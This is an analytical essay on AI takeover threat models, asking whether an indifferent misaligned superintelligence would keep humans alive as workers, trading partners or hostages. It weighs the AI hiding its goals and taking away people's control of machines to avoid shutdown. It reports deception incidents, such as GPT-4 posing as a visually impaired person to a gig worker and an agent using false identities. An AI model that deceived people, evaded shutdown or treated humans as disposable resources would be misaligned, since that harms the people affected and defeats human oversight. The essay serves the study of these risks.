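# Humans as instruments of an AI's expansion into the universe

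## What it means for an AI to use people

A powerful AI would be using people if it cared nothing for them but kept them alive because they helped it get something else. They might work for it or pay it taxes. It might study them, trade them, or need them to press an "approve" button. Writers on the dangers of AI have mostly discussed this outcome in passing, while arguing over whether such an AI would kill everyone. How likely anyone is to build such an AI is a separate question.

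The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every task. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. The AI is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what its makers intended. Misaligned AIs could range from one that hates people to one that is fond of them in some warped way. The relevant kind here is indifferent and gives no weight, for or against, to human lives and welfare in themselves.

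To value things "in themselves" is to place what philosophers call final value on them. An agent places instrumental value on things it wants because they help it get something else, as most people want money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, for example, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction and planning, so the thesis is compatible with objective moral truths. A brilliant planner might lack whatever it takes to grasp them or act on them. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), answering a list of propositions from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known theorist, agreed that AIs are not "automatically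 nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

If Bostrom is right, an indifferent AI is at least possible, and people can have only instrumental value for it, or none.

### Why most goals call for resources

The standard argument that even a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, can lead an AI to do harm comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described "drives", or tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking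 into computers or robbing banks, so it has a reason to do both.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) identified space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as the basic resources, because more of them helps with almost any goal. Most resources lie beyond Earth, so he expected AI systems to explore space, and to hurry, since the first to reach a region can keep others out. He gave five ways to get a resource that someone else already holds: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. An AI that cares only about the resource has no special reason to trade and picks whichever method is most efficient. Much of the disagreement over the use of people is about which method that would be.

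Bostrom developed the same idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble with everything else they want, without having a drive to do it. He also addressed the objection that an AI with no interest in social status would eventually have enough resources.

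Bostrom argued that an AI would eventually need very little effort to acquire more resources. Once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, it can gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe by building and launching one probe that works. Even a small benefit would justify that effort. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences around the planet or computers to plan its affairs. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more equipment to check that it had really made 32. Impatience wouldn't prevent expansion either, since an AI that discounts the future gives less weight to the resources needed for next century's probe as well as to the benefit. Bostrom allowed that an agent without efficient space technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort,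 and that a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that the thesis is as general as Bostrom supposed. He used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some common tendencies, including biases towards choices that leave less to luck and towards keeping one's desires as they are, but he concluded that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to acquire resources. One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like the ones on Bostrom's list, and that models of a single choice leave out the main use of resources, which is in later choices. The reply seems strong, at least against the single-choice models. The dispute is about how many possible AIs would expand, so it matters less for an AI that is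 already expanding into space.

### Where the question came from

Most writers who accept the argument about resources draw a bleak conclusion from it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a machine with almost any final goal would want the resources that people depend on. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is an AI that consumes the Earth and wipes out humanity in the process, and they treat every scenario with survivors as niche.

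An old reply to concerns about AI risk is that machines will need us. Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that they would need people to help them reproduce. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was writing a survey of responses to AI risk, with a category called "They Will Need Us", but he had only two examples for it. One was Butler's argument, and the other came from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a machine cannot prove. Sotala asked the readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place, whether they had met others.

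He already had enough citations for the claim that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, so he asked only for an argument that an AI would lose something essentially irreplaceable by destroying humanity. The replies offered little. One reader suggested that AIs would keep people as objects of study. Another passed on a remark from an interview with the novelist Vernor Vinge that if all the machines went away, people would build them again, so keeping people amounts to keeping a backup. Someone else pointed out that an AI could need humans and the outcome could still be bad. The survey came out in December 2014 as Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*.

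### What counts as use

An AI uses people, in the sense meant here, when it keeps them alive because what they do, know or are advances its goal. Several other fates are similar enough to be confused with being used.

An AI might kill people because they threaten it. Omohundro's chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. People would also threaten a superintelligence because, having just built one, they could build another with different goals.

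An AI might also take people's bodies as raw material. In probably the best-known sentence of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In ordinary English that would count as using people, but it falls outside the definition because the AI values the atoms and can collect them only by killing the person.

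An AI could also kill everyone even if it had no use for their atoms. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. For instance, if an AI surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze.

An AI might also ignore people and take what it needs from somewhere else. In the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rightly list this possibility separately from the idea of humans as valuable trading partners. People who are ignored lose their protection when the AI wants the land they live on, rather than when it finds a better trading partner.

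Finally, an AI might keep people because it likes them. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are kept because people enjoy having them around. An AI with that attitude to humans values them for their own sake, so it isn't indifferent to them and falls outside this subject.

Under the definition, a paid worker clearly counts as used, regardless of wages, consent or working conditions, though these do affect whether the AI wrongs the worker. A hostage also counts as used, despite doing no work, because the hostage is useful to the AI as a person whom somebody else wants back. That usefulness lasts only as long as the other person is around and still cares.

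Pets are harder to classify. A farmer uses a dog to guard sheep, but an owner who keeps a dog out of fondness isn't using it. If an owner feels nothing for the dog and wants only the pleasant sensation of stroking it, the definition counts this as use, because the owner would replace the dog with a cushion that felt better to stroke. An AI whose final goal is to collect human approval uses the people who supply it in the same way.

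Only a living thing counts as being used here, so an animal in a research colony counts but a stuffed one in a museum doesn't, although both provide knowledge. This matters in practice for people because an AI that wants information about humans may get most of it from preserved bodies or brain scans, without keeping anyone alive.

### The keeping condition

The considerations that the various authors raise fit into one comparison. An indifferent AI keeps people while

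v + k > a + r

No single author puts it this way; it is a summary of the debate, and a simplified one. The letters stand for the following.

- v is people's contribution, meaning whatever their work, knowledge or mere existence adds to the AI's goal.
- k is the cost of removing them, which includes any fighting and the loss of whatever breaks down in their absence.
- a is the alternative yield of what they occupy: what the AI would get from the land, energy and matter that people take up, including what goes into keeping them alive, if it put those things to their next best purpose.
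- r is the danger they pose, through sabotage or revolt or by building a rival AI.

The third term is what Yudkowsky meant when he called leaving people alive an opportunity cost, in the list that Caplan answered. All four terms are expected amounts of whatever the AI finally wants (digits of pi, say), which it estimates over its planning horizon, the stretch of future it takes into account. A long horizon tends to make a few decades of useful work matter less, but it doesn't force the AI to decide once for all time. The AI can keep people now and remove them later, so it compares removing them at once with keeping them at least for a while, following the consequences of each plan to the end of the horizon.

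People can pass this test even when v, the value of their contribution, is zero. If removing them would take more resources than the AI would gain from their land and their absence, it ignores them. The AI uses people when they pass only because of their contribution. The opposite of being ignored is death as a by-product of industry. There k, the resources needed to remove people, is zero because the AI's ordinary business already kills them, and the AI would have to devote resources to shelter or heating to keep anyone alive.

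The answer may also differ among the eight billion people alive. An AI probably learns less from the thousandth specimen than from the first, but each additional person needs about as much room and food as the last. An AI could easily find that the condition holds for ten thousand people and fails for everyone else. It would then have killed nearly everyone while still using people in the full sense of the definition.

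### Three periods

Bostrom wrote that it might be possible to arrange things so that an AI best pursues its own goal by promoting human welfare. But an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would change its behaviour as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying the human species than by cooperating with it. Much therefore depends on when this happens, and the AI's expansion can be divided roughly into three periods.

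In the first, the AI depends on human industry. People run the power stations, mine the metals, and make and repair the chips, so v is large. The value of k is also large, because an AI that removed these people would cut off its own supplies. The danger r may be large as well, since people who run a power station can also switch it off.

The second period begins when machines can do all the work on Earth, including making more machines. Factories then no longer stop for lack of people, so k drops. The effect on v is less clear and depends partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In an example with invented numbers, v starts at 6, k at 5, a at 2 and r at 4, so v + k is 11 and a + r is 6, which is comfortably in people's favour. If v and k then both fall to 1 while a and r stay the same, v + k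 is 2 against 6, and the balance is no longer in their favour.

In the third period the AI builds in space. Earth becomes a small part of what it has or can reach, so sparing the planet means giving up a smaller share of its total. It would still be giving something up, and an AI that can take both the asteroids and the Earth doesn't need to choose between them.

The boundaries between these periods are blurry, and their order isn't guaranteed. An AI might launch its first probes while human technicians still make its chips. The first period, when the AI needs people to do its work, will last for a time that depends mostly on how soon machines can build and repair other machines without human help.

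## People as workers before machines can do everything

In the first of the three periods, an AI that killed everyone would cut off its own power and spare parts. Even where machines already do the work, people maintain them. The number of people involved in a single repair gives an idea of how many the AI would need.

### Replacing a transformer

Suppose a large transformer burns out at the substation that supplies a data centre. The transformer lowers the high voltage of long-distance power lines to a level the data centre can use. A repair crew disconnects it, tests it and finds it beyond repair. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, so a new one can take more than a year to arrive.

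A transformer's core needs thin sheets of a special steel, which a steelworks has to roll. The coils need copper, which requires a mine, a smelter and a wire mill. In the transformer factory, workers wind the coils, insulate them with paper made from wood pulp, dry everything in an oven and fill the tank with oil from a refinery. The finished transformer may weigh hundreds of tonnes. A haulage firm has to find a route whose bridges can carry it, and then a crane crew and electricians install it.

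Everyone in this chain relies on other people. The lorry driver needs diesel and food, and the factory oven has electronics that also fail. A superintelligence could take over the information work, such as finding the fault, placing the order and planning the route, but it would still need somebody or something to tighten the bolts. Making a new chip involves an even longer chain, because the most advanced chip factories rely on specialised machines and very pure materials that only a few suppliers can provide.

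*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an online essay by someone who had supported Google's data-centre hardware, bases its main argument on this dependence. It seemed to the author that most people, even in technology, never notice how often computers break and how many repairs it takes to keep them running. The essay was written for a prize whose organisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if someone builds human-level AI by 2070. The author thought 5% more realistic, largely because an AI that suddenly killed everyone would destroy the supply chains that keep it running.

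One reader replied that computers could last quite a while without repairs. An AI could keep many of its disks switched off as spares, store extra copies of its data, and perhaps get through a decade that way. Disks, fans and capacitors usually fail before the chips, which are the hardest parts to make.

The reply seems right about computers but weaker on their power supply, although the reader thought similar tricks would work there. A gas-fired power station needs fuel every day. Solar panels and batteries would be easier to leave alone for years, so an AI that had prepared for this might survive. But unless it already had robots good enough to start rebuilding industry, it couldn't expand, because its stock of computers would slowly shrink and it couldn't make more. The reader accepted that robotics was the main uncertainty.

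Responding to an earlier version of the argument, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said it was a good one against "suddenly killing humans" but not against "gradually automating away all humans". The essay's author agreed that gradual automation was likely. If so, the need for people to do repairs only delays the AI until machines can replace them, and the important question is how long those machines take to build.

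### From directed workers to robot factories

In *The industrial explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) of the research organisation Forethought try to work out how fast machines could take over physical production. They assume that AI can already do all cognitive work, and they expect three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. In *The industrial explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, partly because good instructions might narrow the gap between average workers and the best ones. David Manheim objected in comments on the paper that they had assumed too narrow a spread of ability. If the best workers are many times better than the average, the gain could be much larger than they estimated. But that depends on how much of the best workers' advantage an AI can pass on through instructions, and some skills, such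 as a welder's steady hand, take practice.

At this stage people would be worth more to an indifferent AI than ever before, because each person would produce more under its direction. In the keeping condition, v (what people contribute) would rise before it fell.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that, with current physical technology and full automation of cognitive work, the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. At that rate, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. Because the estimate covers the whole production system, it assumes that robots can make everything the system needs. If they could make everything except one type of bearing, the system could grow only as fast as people supplied the bearings.

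*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, makes robots look even more attractive. Its calculation assumes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock as fast as a person, and replaces one $30-an-hour worker on every shift. The robot would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. This is consistent with a doubling time of a year, because a buyer can recover the price of a robot long before the economy has built a second set of all the mines and factories that produced it.

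The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build almost anything the laws of physics allow. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between the Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set. One reader of the original analysis objected to its use of living things as a guide to the fastest possible doubling time, since evolution need not have produced the fastest design. Nobody has built such machines, so these estimates are much more speculative than those for robots.

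People would already have lost their place in production by then, so nanotechnology matters here mainly as a possible shortcut. One reader of the essay on hardware thought a superintelligence might find repairs trivially easy with tiny robots. Another listed what would have to be true for people to stay necessary: molecular nanotechnology is impossible, robots can't practically maintain infrastructure, and nobody can engineer a creature that does maintenance much better than humans. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would need people forever, but it hardly weakens the idea that an AI would need them for a time, which requires only that each alternative takes a while to develop.

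### Robots in late 2026

Companies are now making humanoid robots in fairly large numbers. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, Chinese shipments were about 18,000 in 2025 and should reach 62,500 in 2026. In October, Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had started making its Optimus robot and that Elon Musk thought customers could receive theirs in 2027.

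The jobs are mostly simple. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) covers a deal between Humanoid, a British robot company, and Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier. Humanoid estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 robots will work in Schaeffler's factories by 2032, and the first of them will mostly handle boxes. Schaeffler will also supply Humanoid with at least a million actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. Robots would then be working for a company that makes robot parts, which is a small part of the loop that Hadshar and Davidson have in mind, though moving boxes is much simpler than making actuators. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes another plan, to bring up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials go well.

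About a dozen humanoid robots have been moving parts for a year at a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings. City News Service reports a success rate above 98% and a total output of over 60,000 parts. The robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At the worker's speed, one person could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. A fixed robotic arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, so machines can already work faster than people. People's remaining advantage is that they can switch to a different product without anyone rebuilding the production line, and the humanoids are an attempt to match that.

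More skilled work is further off. The same report forecasts that humanoids won't do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least another eight years.

Robots also have trouble with places they haven't seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its machines in 30 unfamiliar homes on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. Figure says they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is fast progress, but failing nearly half the time would be dangerous in electrical work at a substation.

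If the 62,500 robots of 2026 doubled every year, there would be a billion after 14 years. But the yearly doubling in Forethought's analysis begins only when robots can do all the work of making more robots, and nothing in these reports suggests they are close to that.

### How long the AI would need people

Estimates of how long an AI would need human workers run from almost no time to a century, but none is a careful forecast of when the last necessary human job would disappear. Those who expect a superintelligence to invent nanotechnology quickly think it would hardly need people. Forethought's tenfold rise in output "within a few years" suggests that human workers would matter for years, but leaves open how long the move to robots would then take. The figure of at least eight years for skilled work in car factories presumably assumes human engineers working at a normal pace. The essay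 on hardware mentions 100 years, but no one in the discussion answered a reader who asked where the number came from.

How long an AI would need human workers depends largely on how far intelligence can replace practical experience. The robots in the bearing factory needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and their makers found that laboratory tests couldn't reproduce the oil stains, changing light and passing workers of a real factory. A superintelligence would need fewer attempts and might do much of the training in simulation, but it would still have to wait for factories to be built and machines to arrive. A few years to a couple of decades seems more plausible to me than a much shorter or longer period, but there is little evidence for any number.

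The hardware essay suggests that one sign of the end of this period would be fully automated data centres that can keep running without the global supply chain, and no data centre is close to that today.

An AI would have good reasons to shorten the period in which it depends on human workers, since those people could also find out its real goals or build a rival. One of the essay's readers thought these threats much more serious than having to build some mines and power plants itself. The AI could shorten the period without violence by encouraging people to do more robotics research, as another reader pointed out. Companies are already doing that research for profit.

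An AI would also have reasons to wait before replacing human workers, who already exist, know their jobs and arrange their own food and housing. The first good robots might be more useful building new factories than replacing people in old ones. And an AI that got rid of its workers too early might never recover.

Suppose an AI plans over a million years. Waiting an extra ten years takes up only 0.001% of that time, so the AI should wait if hurrying would add even a 1% chance of a fatal breakdown. But if people have a 1% chance each year of discovering its goals and shutting it down, waiting ten years carries a risk of almost 10%, and the AI should hurry. Because the lost time hardly matters to an AI this patient, the decision depends on which risk is larger. The AI could also try to reduce the risk of being shut down while still using the workers, by hiding its goals or by taking away people's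 control over the machines they look after.

### Paying people

An AI without robots could get people to work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or forcing them. Payment is the simplest, because most people will do an ordinary job without asking what their employer ultimately wants. The AI would need money, which it could earn or steal, and probably a company to act as the legal employer.

In one small trial of AI management in 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It had no body, so it messaged Andon Labs' staff for physical help, and they came to fill the fridge. At one point it claimed that it would deliver products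 in person. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase of the experiment, found that newer models rarely had a loss-making week but still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the models from bad deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping model tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

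Andon Labs then let its agents actually hire people. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent hiring for a café advertised for a barista, sorted through the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Another agent hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, so they have a human company to rely on if the AI fails. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the voice of the shop's agent, describes the two workers as much better with customers in person than the agent had expected. An AI's description of its own staff is weak evidence, but it fits with what happened at the café.

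Staff at a Stockholm café run by an AI agent supplied judgement as well as labour, and often knew better than the agent. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison, a programmer, objected to experiments like this taking up the time of outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part. The café is roughly a small-scale version of Forethought's first stage. A superintelligence wouldn't make mistakes like these, but it might still need workers to tell it what they could see.

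RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, was meant to let AI agents hire people directly. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February (32.7%) had been posted through software rather than the ordinary web page. This doesn't show how many of the employers were AIs, because a person can post a job through software and an AI agent can use a web page. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median listing attracted 29 applications.

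YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked at 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, all but one on RentAHuman. Almost half (48.5%) asked for some action in the physical world. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and nobody had verified the labels. More than half of the 779 listings had already been cancelled. The study did not examine whether anyone did the work or got paid. Two smaller sites of the same kind were nearly empty.

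Many people will apply for odd jobs from an employer they know nothing about, but there is much less evidence that AI agents have hired many of them.

### Persuasion, deception and force

Persuasion could get an AI help that it couldn't afford to pay for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The strongest human group, elite debaters including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100 more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

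The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can provide. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems replied almost at once with an average of 294. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

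A donation costs the giver something, so this result is more relevant to whether an AI could persuade people to work than a change of opinion on policy would be. Working in a mine every day is still a much bigger commitment than donating. However, an AI could talk to millions of people at once, and it might need only a few of them to agree.

An AI can also lie about who is asking or what the work is for. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get a gig worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar noted, even listings posted through software gave the employer type as "human", so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which an agent used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept its code, without success.

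These cases show that AI systems can enlist people for a task, sometimes by deceiving them without having been told to, but not that an AI has recruited people for a long plan of its own. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave their agents shops to run. AISI concluded that its agent was trying to complete its assigned task, but couldn't tell how far the agent understood that its actions were real. These small jobs are also weak evidence about running an industry, which requires coordinating the work of millions of people for years. Companies already organise work on that scale, so an AI might do better to gain control of them, by buying them or advising their managers, than to recruit people one at a time.

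There is less evidence for force than for the other methods, since none of these cases involved an AI forcing anyone to work. An AI could threaten people or cut off their money and food, but without robots it would need human guards, whom it would have to pay, persuade or deceive. Human dictators also rely on guards, and this has often worked because a few guards can control many workers. Skilled repair work is harder to control. An electrician working under threat can leave a connection loose, and the guard may not know enough to notice. Forcing the people who run power stations would therefore raise r, the danger that people pose, when the AI depends on them most. Force becomes easier once the AI has robots that can act as guards, but by then robots can probably do some of the work too.

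### Whom dependence protects

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, another online essay, argues that an AI that relies on people for electricity and electronic parts would protect them, and might even prevent a nuclear war or the creation of dangerous viruses. The argument has some force while the AI depends on people. A nuclear war would destroy its power supply, so it would have a strong reason to prevent one, whether or not it cared about the victims.

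The essay compares people to farm animals, which no longer have to find their own food because humans need them. A reader pointed out that many farm animals fare badly under this arrangement. Egg farms kill male chicks at birth because they cannot lay eggs. The demand for eggs protects hens only as egg layers. By the same logic, an AI that needed electricians would have a reason to keep electricians.

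In practice, the AI's dependence on workers might at first protect nearly everyone. The electricians need farmers, doctors and lorry drivers, and if the AI expected to depend on them for more than a generation, it would need children and teachers too. Workers also care about people who aren't useful to the AI. Many would stop work or turn to sabotage if it killed their parents or neighbours, so it would have a reason to leave those people alone. And while it had no robots, it would struggle to kill one group without disrupting the rest of the economy.

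That wide protection would shrink as machines took over. The AI could safely let some people die before it had replaced every worker. If robots could do all but a few trades, it could gather the remaining workers and their families in one place and stop supplying everyone else. Those workers might be extremely valuable for a while, for example if they made a bearing that robots couldn't, but their value would give the AI a strong reason to automate their work next.

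Once robots can make bearings, the AI no longer needs workers to make them. It might still keep the workers if their work were worth more to it than the land, food and energy they used.

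## Whether human work would stay worth what it costs

People can still be useful when a machine does everything better than they can. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant may still employ the assistant, because typing takes time she could spend on cases. Optimists often use this principle, called comparative advantage, to argue that a superintelligence would do better by trading with people than by getting rid of them.

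### Two countries that trade

The principle of comparative advantage comes from the economist David Ricardo. Yudkowsky doesn't think it would protect people from a superintelligence, but in 2024 he explained it with an example. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, both make hotdogs and buns, and Freedonia is faster at both.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
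| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, or 26 hours in all. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in all.

Suppose Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours and no buns. Both countries still get 30 of each, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

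Both can gain because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it needs for a hotdog. Any exchange rate between those two numbers leaves both better off, and Yudkowsky uses two buns per hotdog. If Freedonia could push the rate down to 1.51 buns, it would get nearly all the benefit. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that the same is true of AI, since both sides benefit from trade but comparative advantage doesn't determine how they divide the benefits.

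### What the example takes for granted

The example compares trading with being left alone. It assumes that both countries continue to exist, that neither can take the other's land or energy, and that Freedonia can't make more workers of its own. A superintelligence might be able to make all of these assumptions false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot of land feeds one person, who makes 2 units of machine parts a year for an AI in return for medicine that the AI can make with almost no resources. If the AI put solar panels on the plot instead, they could power machines that make 5 units a year. The AI gets 2 units by trading with the person and nothing by ignoring them, so it gains from trade, as Ricardo's principle implies. But it would get 5 units by taking the plot.

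In the keeping condition, the person's contribution, v, is 2 units a year and the plot's alternative yield, a, is 5. If removing the person takes 30 units and the person poses no danger, the AI breaks even after ten years. An AI that plans further ahead than that should take the plot. The 30 units are a weak protection because the AI spends them once and then gains an extra 3 units every year.

The result changes if the AI can build machines but can't seize land. It would then pay up to 5 units a year in rent, which would benefit a person who owns the plot. A tenant whose work brings in 2 units couldn't match that rent and would have to leave.

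If the AI can seize land but can't build machines, the land is worth nothing to it without the worker. It would keep the worker alive but wouldn't have to trade, since it could demand the parts and provide enough food to keep the work going. Human work can therefore be worth the resources it takes, even if the workers get only what they need to live.

In late 2025 Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published a small web tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. The people still get work even when the AIs are far better at everything. Lermen (2025), in *Comparative advantage and AI*, objected that the AIs' owners could keep adding more of them instead of stopping at ten. He also pointed out that the tool had people making craft furniture and giving each other therapy, neither of which an AI would want. Krier seems to have been claiming less than Lermen first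 supposed, since by Lermen's account Krier didn't think comparative advantage would be enough to make AI go well.

Lermen also argued that humans don't trade with ants, but just take what they want or leave them alone. One reader replied that humans don't trade with insects because insects can't make agreements. If they could, people would happily give mosquitoes stored blood in return for a promise never to bite, and both species would gain. This is a good answer to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak, and it applies to people, who can make agreements. But the mosquitoes would only be promising not to do harm, so the deal would reduce r, the danger they pose, without making them useful. It would last only until killing them took fewer resources than feeding them, which another reader thought might happen soon.

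### Horses and better trading partners

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the horse. Comparative advantage didn't stop owners from sending horses to glue factories after cars arrived, because the theory assumes that workers continue to exist, while owners keep a horse only if its work is worth the cost of its hay.

Tractors took decades to replace horses. Canals and railways had left horses with plenty of work, so in 1900 that work might have seemed safe from machines. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, early tractors were a poor replacement for horses, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. Only 5% had a tractor and neither animal. But tractors kept improving, and the number of horses in the United States was 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960.

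Horses lost out even though their food got cheaper. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that this happened because horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. A population can fall as far as the horse population did without mass slaughter if its owners stop breeding replacements, and an AI in no hurry could reduce the human population the same way.

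Some economists think comparing workers to horses is misleading. John Horton argues that horses did badly because they had only one skill, pulling and pushing things, whereas even low-skilled workers can do many jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary automation will replace workers as tractors replaced horses. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which by definition is better than people at practically every task. Versatile workers can look for more kinds of jobs, but they still need one that pays enough to cover food and housing.

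In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht notes that the economist Wassily Leontief had a similar worry in the early 1980s. Albrecht accepts that if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage for AI leads to using it for everything. But he objects that people who compare workers to horses assume perfect substitution without arguing for it.

Soares claims more generally that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their matter into a better trading partner. He gives the example of cows, which people keep partly because nobody knows how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat cheaply, the number of cows may fall as the number of horses did.

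Taken literally, this is a weak argument about people, since a human body contains about 70 kilograms of very common elements that an AI could easily find elsewhere. But a person also needs decades of food, water, warmth and space, which add up to far more than the body itself. If an AI can use those supplies to run a machine that does the person's job better, the machine is a better partner than the person, whatever the AI does with the body.

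### Computing power as the scarce resource

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks people could have well-paid jobs. In his example, a fixed amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour by running an AI doctor, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor would produce $200. Having the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient is therefore better, for a total of $2,200, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

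Critics often tell Smith that computing power will become very cheap. He replies that a richer economy also has more valuable uses for it, so using it for medicine will always mean giving up something else. His argument depends on whether AI needs something scarce that people don't. AI and people both need energy, but people don't need chips, and making chips takes much more than energy. He mentions Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

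This restores the assumption that the AI can't make more workers of its own. In the example of the plot, the AI has no use for more solar panels if it has no chips for them to power, so the alternative yield a drops to almost nothing and 2 units of parts a year are worth having. The reply also holds if the AI ignores the law, because breaking the law doesn't produce chips.

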